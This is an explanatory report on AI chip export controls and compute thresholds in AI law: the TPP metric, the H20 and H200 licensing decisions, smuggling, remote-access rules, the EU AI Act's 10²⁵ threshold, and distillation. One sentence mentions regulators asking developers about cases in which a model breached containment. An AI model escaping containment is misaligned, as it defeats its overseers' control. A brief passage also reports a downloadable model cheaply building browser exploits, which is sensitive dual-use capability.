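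Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, welcomed the H20 restriction as a way to stop China from stockpiling chips. It told the government that the newest Chinese chips nominally matched competitors in processing speed, but used much more power and were made by companies with serious production problems. Anthropic was using foreign availability to argue for a strict limit rather than a looser one.

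The restriction on the H20 lasted about three months. In July 2025 the administration said it would grant licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from the licensed sales. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the reversal by saying the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. No new public evidence about the chip's military uses had appeared in the meantime. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

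### Quotas for countries and rules for factories

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued two rules that used the same metric for other purposes. One, the AI Diffusion Rule, which also limited the export of trained models, would have required licenses worldwide and set quotas for most countries outside a group of close allies. Unlike a limit on individual chips, these quotas would have capped the total computing power exported to a country. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the quota as 790 million TPP per country, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which a country could double by making certain commitments to the US government.

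The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents the American semiconductor industry, called the approach "poorly calibrated" and said it would cover older chips and consumer products already in use worldwide (SIA, 2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

The other January 2025 rule applies to factories that make chips designed by other companies. A factory may not know a design's TPP, and a dishonest customer could understate it. Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore sets out "objective, bright-line rules". The factory must presume that an advanced chip is over the limit unless the government trusts the designer or reliable evidence shows that the chip is below it. Acceptable evidence includes a count of fewer than 30 billion transistors,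 which the packaging company can estimate from the chip's area. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises automatically to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. In 1999, the Defense Department had refused that kind of automatic increase for computers.

### The January 2026 rule

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 has 6.7 times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20. Five weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

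To get that review, a seller must have an independent American laboratory test samples from every shipment. The seller must also show that the exports will not delay any American customer's order, and the buyer must screen its own customers so that no military user gets remote access. The total TPP of a chip model exported to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had delivered a million H200s in the United States, for example, it could export up to 500,000, ten times the quota that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given most countries. The presumption of denial still applies to chips reexported from third countries and to Chinese companies' data centers elsewhere. BIS expected about 100 more license applications a year.

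This rule also makes it much harder to design a chip to fit the limit, because it covers only models already on sale in the United States when BIS published it. The H20 was made for China and had no American sales, so it could not qualify under the 50 percent condition, even though it is much weaker than the H200.

### Where 21,000 came from

The administration almost certainly set the January 2026 limits to fit the products it wanted to allow. The rule names two chips as examples, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X performs about 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,300 × 16 = 20,800, about 1 percent below the TPP limit. Its memory bandwidth is 6,000 GB/s. A TPP limit of 16,000 would have allowed the H200 but not the MI325X. Nvidia's next chip, the B200, has a TPP of about 36,000, so BIS could have set the limit at 25,000 or 30,000 and still excluded it.

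The rule contains no calculation of what a Chinese buyer could do with a chip just above the 21,000 threshold but not with one just below it. This would be hard to calculate because buyers use these chips by the thousand. It takes about 227 H200s to match the peak processing speed of 100 B200s. The H200s draw about 159 kilowatts, compared with 100 for the B200s, and need more connections, which makes the work more expensive but seldom impossible.

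The limit seems designed to preserve an American lead. It is not based purely on availability, since China could not buy comparable chips in large numbers elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the change was necessary to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI, and that the conditions were meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Nvidia's chief executive later described a similar principle in the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), saying that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. To keep the lead the same size, a limit chosen this way has to rise whenever Nvidia releases a better chip, regardless of what the older chips can do.

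Critics object that even chips one generation old could let China catch up. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Anthropic and others who favor strict controls think the United States has a short time to use its advantage in computing power, because AI may soon do much of the work of building better AI. Huang and others on his side expect slower change and think tighter controls would speed up China's own chip industry.

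Rhodium Group estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies in 2030:

| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Looser, with rentals through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement, with no H200 licenses | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls make a large difference only if Chinese production grows slowly. The estimates combine H200 licenses with smuggling and remote access, so they do not isolate the effect of the 21,000 limit. But they come closer than the rule does to measuring China's total computing power, which is what critics fear.

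### The comparison with the 1990s

James Lewis, in *H200*, argues that the United States is repeating the failure of its earlier computer controls. Buyers got around the MTOPS limit by combining chips that each fell below it, and faster chips kept making the limit obsolete. Lewis thinks the same is true of AI chips. He says the earlier controls also encouraged China to invest in its own chip industry, now the third-largest by his account, and he expects the new controls to strengthen it further. In his view, export controls can make an opponent's programs more expensive and less capable, but not by enough to justify the damage to American companies.

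He is right that the basic weakness of a per-chip limit is still that buyers can combine chips. The performance density limit partly addresses this by covering the small, efficient chips that would be cheapest to combine. His point about obsolescence is less convincing. Officials in the 1990s kept raising the limit because it had been passed by ordinary office computers, which nobody could control. The government's 2026 increase was a choice, because an AI chip of the H200's class costs tens of thousands of dollars and very few companies can design or manufacture one.

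The controls' effect on China's chip industry is harder to judge. China wanted to make its own chips before 2022 and would probably have kept trying without the controls, but a ban on foreign chips also gives Chinese manufacturers customers they might otherwise have lost to Nvidia. If Lewis is right about the size of that effect, strict controls could cause the fast growth in Chinese chip production that, by Rhodium Group's estimates, removes most of the controls' benefit.

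### Smuggling

Nvidia sold the A800, H800 and H20 openly, and each complied with the published limits when it came out. Smugglers move chips that exceed the limits into China without a license. A regulator can respond to chips designed to stay within the limits by changing the metric, as BIS did in 2023, but a better metric does not prevent smuggling.

Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes his admission: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." In his written statement, Huang said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

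*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. That would be 750,000 to a million chips if each one needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. Part of the evidence is trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much in Taiwanese servers as Taiwan reports sending there. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so servers that went through a third country would explain the gap without any smuggling. But servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged about $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. This is good evidence that many AI servers took that route, though the 1.5 gigawatt total also depends on private data.

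Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, shows how hard it can be to identify a customer. Chris McGuire writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a newly formed Singapore company took it over. Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Three weeks before the ownership change, BIS had extended the controls to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. The Commerce Department put the company on a trade blacklist on November 23, 2026, and investigators have yet to establish what Nvidia knew.

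McGuire also points out that American rules do not prohibit selling AI chips to Chinese companies inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues believe that the United States is the largest source of the chips that end up in China.

### Remote access

A Chinese company can rent time on a chip in a Malaysian data center and use it over the internet. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power this way was outside its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014. A rental could therefore be legal even if selling the same chip to the same company would have required a license.

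The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this on November 19 by regulating rentals through the chips themselves. An exporter now needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data center that starts such a service later also needs a license, and existing services have 90 days to get one. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos. It also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to American companies that meet reporting requirements, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

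Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million TPP in total. A data center could provide 757 H200s or 333 B200s without exceeding it. The rule adds together the TPP of linked data centers, meaning those that share resources and balance their workloads as a unified whole. This makes it difficult to train one large model on several small rentals, since the training would tend to link the data centers. It appears to do less to restrict a customer who rents 700 chips from each of ten unconnected providers and runs separate copies of a finished model on them. The threshold applies per data center, much as the exempt amounts of toxins apply to each investigator and not to a whole university.

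The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes its own rules, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing and directing this one. The government describes the harm broadly, from weapons of mass destruction to cyberattacks and disinformation, and is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027.

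### Bills before Congress

Congress may soon write chip thresholds into law. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that lawmakers were adding three export control measures to the annual defense bill. The last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed on December 3 to include them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

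The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell chips, including the B200, to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would directly address smuggling by requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported chips. The MATCH Act would restrict the machines that make chips. Congress is also considering a Remote Access Security Act. For now, Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 in China, even under license.

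The U.S. Senate's *AI Overwatch Final Bill Text* covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and applies the 2023 density limits to chips with a lower TPP. It also covers chips with memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 GB/s, interconnect bandwidth of at least 1,100 GB/s, or a combined bandwidth of at least 1,700 GB/s. The H20 is below the processing thresholds but would be covered because of its memory bandwidth. S. 4456, a bill in the U.S. Congress, and a House amendment from June have the same processing and memory limits.

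BIS could not change these numbers until two years after the government had sent Congress a required strategy on AI. The 1998 defense act also slowed changes to the computer limits, and a series of those limits were already obsolete when they took effect. AI chips are easier to control than office computers were, so a strict limit might last longer. But fixed metrics would give designers at least two years to look for a kind of performance that the law does not count, as Nvidia did with memory bandwidth.

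The June amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026) partly guards against this by also covering chips that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to those on the control list. That wording would make redesigns riskier for Nvidia, but it is less certain than a numerical threshold. The December 2025 version (U.S. Congress, H.R. 6875) exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centers. This would spare gaming cards, but a chip's status would depend partly on how the seller marketed it.

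Another proposed amendment to the defense bill (House Rules Committee, 2026) would order an assessment of AI chips from Huawei and other Chinese companies, including their processing speed, memory bandwidth, manufacturing cost, and yield (the share of chips that work). Officials would need those figures to set an availability-based threshold.

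## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

Chip limits apply to hardware, but several other laws apply to AI models based on their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. American rules have used 10²⁶, ten times as many.

| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Can a developer rebut it? | Who can change the number |
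|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Yes | European Commission |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 | No | Commerce Department |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | 10²⁶ | Never enforced, repealed in November 2026 | No | BIS |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 | No | State legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No | State legislature, and perhaps the financial regulator |

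### Six operations per parameter per token

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer feeds it text in tokens, which are words or word fragments. Predicting each token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. Training compute is therefore roughly

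C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU threshold. With 17 trillion tokens the total is 1.02 × 10²⁵, just above it.

The formula assumes that a model uses all its parameters for every token, but many newer models use only some of them. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. Counting all of them would give about 6 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold.

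A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second each would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method. Unlike the American chip metric, they count every operation equally, whatever its bit length. The estimate need only be accurate to within 30 percent, so a developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10²⁵.

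### What the EU threshold triggers

The AI Act requires the developers of all general-purpose models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A general-purpose model is one that can competently do many different tasks. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text.

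The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure from cyberattacks. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

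A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve chips long before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the run starts.

The developer can argue in its notification that the model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk. It has the burden of proof, and would mainly use benchmark scores to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission will not accept the argument that safety measures have made a highly capable model harmless. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case, and a developer that wins must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

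The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act. It postponed rules for high-risk AI systems and added two prohibitions but did not change the threshold, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

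### The American rules at 10²⁶

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The order also required the Commerce Department to keep the technical conditions for reporting up to date. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

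A week earlier, the AI Diffusion Rule had imposed a much heavier duty at the same threshold. Companies would have needed a license to export the parameters of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted models that anyone could download, as well as closed models less powerful than the best downloadable one. This availability test would have loosened the control automatically as downloadable models improved.

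California's SB 53 requires developers to be open about safety but lets them choose their own safety measures. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, according to the National Law Review. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also report on each model they release. Developers who meet only the compute threshold publish a high-level report, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

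California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). But only the legislature can change them.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that exceeded 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, follows California on which models it covers. Some duties differ, such as the deadline for reporting safety incidents, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. The Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers, gets broad power to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency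 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If that power extends to the definition of a covered model, New York could update its threshold without a vote in the legislature.

The federal government has opposed separate state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of December 11, 2025, that directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order could not override state laws by itself, since only Congress or a court can do that. Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act eight days later.

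### Why 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

The EU set its threshold to single out the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, which estimates that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros as of early 2025. When negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, the Commission said that the threshold covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The Act's preamble calls compute one of several relevant approximations of a model's capabilities and says the initial threshold should change with the technology, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*.

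The threshold of 10²⁵ training operations is neither harm-based nor availability-based. Nobody calculated that models become able to help someone make a weapon at that point. The Commission also says that the level of "high impact capabilities" is not fixed, because the most advanced models keep improving. A developer might therefore escape the duties when competitors release better models, even though its own model is as capable as before. The American chip limit of January 2026 has a similar weakness.

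The 2023 executive order did not explain how it derived its 10²⁶ threshold. The number was above the estimated training compute of every model then known, so the order mainly prepared the government for future models. California and New York then adopted the same number. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might later pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

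The lower EU threshold of 10²³ has a better documented basis. The preamble had suggested that a general-purpose model has at least a billion parameters, so the Commission estimated the training compute of eight models of roughly that size and got results from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³. The Commission had proposed a lower threshold in its public consultation, but raised it after deciding that several smaller research models were unrepresentative. The calculation shows how much compute such models typically take, but not whether regulation should start at a billion parameters.

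### What counts toward the total

Developers rarely train a model in one run on ready-made text. As a general rule, the Commission says they should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and its guidelines apply this rule to several difficult cases.

**Synthetic data.** Developers often train a model on text generated by another model. If that text is not public, they must count the compute used to generate it, including the text they discarded. Suppose the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model used an equally large model to generate 6 trillion tokens and kept the best tenth for training. Generation takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations and raises the total from 9 × 10²⁴ to 1.02 × 10²⁵. Compute spent on public synthetic data does not count, because the data may be indistinguishable from other public text. A developer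 slightly above the threshold could therefore get below it by publishing its synthetic data, but competitors could then use that data too.

**Merged models.** If a developer averages the parameters of two models that each took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train separately, the merged model's training compute counts as 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The merged model exceeds the threshold even if it is hardly better than either original.

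**Distributed runs.** The thresholds count all the compute used to train a model, wherever the chips are. If ten data centers each contribute 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations to one training run, the total is 1.5 × 10²⁵. This avoids the gap that clusters created in the old MTOPS limits. The total is still hard for outsiders to verify, because each data center's records would cover only a tenth of the run.

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model. When the original developer does it, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the compute to the model's total. Another company that fine-tunes the model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same amount of text takes more compute for a larger model.

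The one-third rule seems to leave a gap just below 10²⁵. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and another adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total, 1.05 × 10²⁵, exceeds the threshold, but the second company used slightly less than a third of the original compute, so neither company would normally have the duties that apply above the threshold. The guidelines are not binding and the Commission decides case by case, so it could still object.

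The rule is also a weak indicator of danger, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. The Commission reasons that the original developer cannot foresee the effects of very large modifications, which implies that the developer should anticipate the effects of smaller ones in its own risk assessment.

Developers do not have to count the compute used for evaluations or failed experiments, even when the lessons improve the final model. They also leave out the compute used to train a larger model that a smaller one learns from.

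### The first filter and its critics

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, the best-known defense of these thresholds, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that regulators should use compute as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely. More compute generally produces a more capable model, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, but they can test capabilities only once there is a model to test. Compute is also cheap to measure and hard to reduce without making the model worse. Because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

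Heim and Koessler think evaluation results, not compute, should determine which safety measures a model needs. The EU system fits this advice fairly well, because crossing the threshold leads to testing and the developer can contest the classification. The AI Diffusion Rule fit it less well, because it attached a license requirement directly to its compute threshold.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail. In her view, the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Developers can also improve a finished model without adding to its training compute, by giving it tools or letting it compute for longer before it answers.

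Her examples include small recent models that outperform much larger old ones. Falcon 180B, released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Llama 3 8B, released the next year, took about 7 × 10²³, less than a fifth as many, and did better on common benchmarks. A threshold set between the two would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one.

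This is good evidence that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but weaker evidence against using compute to compare models of the same generation, where the largest training runs still tend to produce the most capable models. Heim and Koessler accept that the proxy is imperfect and needs updating. The main disagreement is over how much it matters if the threshold misses a model. If dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models, a threshold that catches those models gives regulators some warning before smaller ones catch up. It would give no warning if a small specialized model could be the first to do serious harm. The 2023 order set a lower threshold for biological models to try to address that case.

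Hooker suggested replacing fixed numbers with thresholds that move with the distribution of models, and combining compute with other measures of risk. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning later forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. A moving threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far would cover about 15 new models a year.

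A moving threshold would keep the regulator's workload steady, but developers would find it harder to plan, because whether a model was covered would depend on how much compute competitors had used. A moving threshold would also exempt older models from scrutiny without evidence that they had become safer.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models, based on a measure such as annual spending on AI research and development. This would avoid most disputes about which operations belong to which model, and a company could not escape regulation by using its compute more efficiently. California's revenue test partly follows this approach, but it can miss a new company that spends billions on AI before it earns $500 million.

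### Do developers stay below the threshold?

A developer planning to use 1.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train a model could avoid the EU's heavier duties by training on slightly less text. If many developers did so, models would cluster just below 10²⁵, as permitted emissions do below the Clean Air Act's limits.

The best-documented models near the threshold don't suggest this. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the threshold. DeepSeek's V3 is far below the threshold, but DeepSeek had a limited supply of chips and strong commercial reasons to train cheaply. Both models also came out before the EU duties applied, so they show little about how developers behave now.

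A proper test would need dozens of accurate estimates on either side of the threshold. Many developers no longer publish parameter or token counts, and outsiders' estimates are often too rough to distinguish 9 × 10²⁴ from 1.1 × 10²⁵. Developers' own reports to the Commission could also mislead, because the 30 percent margin lets a company near the threshold choose assumptions that put its estimate just below. Contractors did much the same with toxic spill scores in Massachusetts.

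The companies with the largest models probably have little reason to stay below the threshold, because more compute is worth much more to them than avoiding tests they mostly run anyway. A medium-sized company whose best model would only just cross the threshold has more reason to stay below it.

### Designation below the threshold

The EU can also apply the heavier duties to a general-purpose model below 10²⁵. The Commission may designate such a model if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, acting on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission's criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. Under the criteria reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to 10,000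 registered business users in the EU.

This power works like a catch-all clause, but it depends on the model's capabilities and reach rather than the buyer's intentions. It addresses much of Hooker's objection about small but capable models. An official quoted by Pinsent Masons cited this power after acknowledging that many models probably exceeded the threshold and that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute.

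Designation takes effect only when the Commission informs the developer, who can ask for a reassessment after six months. By contrast, a developer that crosses the 10²⁵ threshold has duties from that moment, even if it fails to notify the Commission. The difference matters most for models that anyone can download, because copies may already have spread widely by the time the Commission acts.

The Commission appointed the scientific panel in June 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel has since contributed questions to formal requests for information sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests cover every case in which a model breached containment and what the companies have changed as a result.

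## How computation differs from physical material

Training compute differs from enriched uranium in several ways that affect thresholds, although people who compare AI with nuclear weapons often treat the two as counterparts because both are scarce, measurable and needed in large amounts. Some of these differences only require regulators to revise a threshold more often or count something else as well, but others mean that no threshold could achieve the regulators' aim.

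### Falling compute requirements

The IAEA has used 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as its reference amount for one bomb since the 1970s. Critics wanted to cut the figure to 3 kilograms because bomb designers had become more skilled, but no amount of skill will produce a nuclear explosion from a gram of uranium. Training compute has no known minimum of this kind. Developers keep finding better algorithms and data, so they can match last year's models with fewer operations.

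Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in its February 2026 guide *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year. The estimate is very uncertain, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three lower estimates of roughly threefold to fourfold a year.

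Companies that are catching up may improve faster than the leaders. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an earlier model fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. The institute campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development. A commenter on the post objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Both models are widely thought to have used far more compute than they needed, which makes later models look unusually efficient.

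Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations in December 2026, using 100,000 H100 chips for about a month. Two years later, a competitor wants to match it:

| Yearly fall in required compute | Operations needed in December 2028 | H100s needed for a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 25,000 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 |
| 10-fold | 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| 50-fold | 4 × 10²² | 40 |

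Epoch AI's best guess is that the competitor's model would use a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the American one. To keep covering models of the same ability, legislators would have to divide their threshold by ten every year. In the 1990s, by contrast, officials had to keep raising the limit for computer exports.

Lowering the threshold only works for a while. A single server with eight H100s can perform about 8 × 10²¹ operations in a month. That server could train the equivalent of the 2026 model after a little over four years if requirements fall tenfold a year, or after about eight and a half if they fall threefold. By then a regulator would have to inspect small offices. A compute threshold can therefore delay the spread of a particular ability but probably can't prevent it permanently.

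A threshold works more easily if it is meant only to identify the most advanced models, provided that the leading developers keep using more compute. That condition has become less certain. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far fewer. They included models that advanced the frontier. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one training run. The California and New York thresholds would miss such models. Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June.

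Defenders of compute limits can reasonably reply that some efficiency gains depend on large training runs. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at a scale of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued to 10²³, the reduction would exceed 20,000-fold, though nobody has tested the older design near that scale. If much of the measured progress depends on scale in this way, a cap on training runs would also slow the fall in compute requirements.

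It is unclear how much of the progress this explains. Epoch AI thinks better data accounts for much of it, and better data may help small runs too. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers the related question of whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more chips. Davidson agrees that scale-dependent gains make this less likely but guesses that the effect is small.

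Another Epoch AI figure is easy to confuse with these estimates. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. They measured what it costs to run a finished model on test questions, which also depends on chip prices and competition between sellers. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 75 percent on a science exam in January 2025 at about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents. The figure shows how quickly more people can afford to use an ability, but it is the wrong rate for lowering a training threshold each year.

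### Copying and distillation

Inspectors can discover a theft of uranium because the remaining stock weighs less. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the IAEA's method of comparing what came in with what went out has no counterpart for models. The copy can also be easy to carry. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, and at one byte each, the whole model fits on a portable hard drive.

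Someone who receives a copy of a model also avoids the cost of training it. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a downloadable model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security patches that had not yet reached users. An attacker who repeated this would pay to run the model but would not train one, so a training threshold would never apply to them.

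Distillation is a slower way to copy ability. A developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which retained 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. If the same ratio held for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the smaller model would need only 3 × 10²⁴, which is below both the European and the American thresholds. DistilBERT was tiny by current standards, so the ratio may be quite different for a large model.

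On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

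Whether a distilled model can surpass the model it learned from matters more for thresholds than who is right about the companies. Epoch AI points out that distillation makes existing abilities cheaper to reproduce but does not by itself produce more advanced ones. Someone still has to train the first model with a given ability, usually at great expense, and a threshold can apply to that developer. A regulator can require the developer to test the model and protect it from theft before releasing it, and to watch for customers who collect outputs in bulk.

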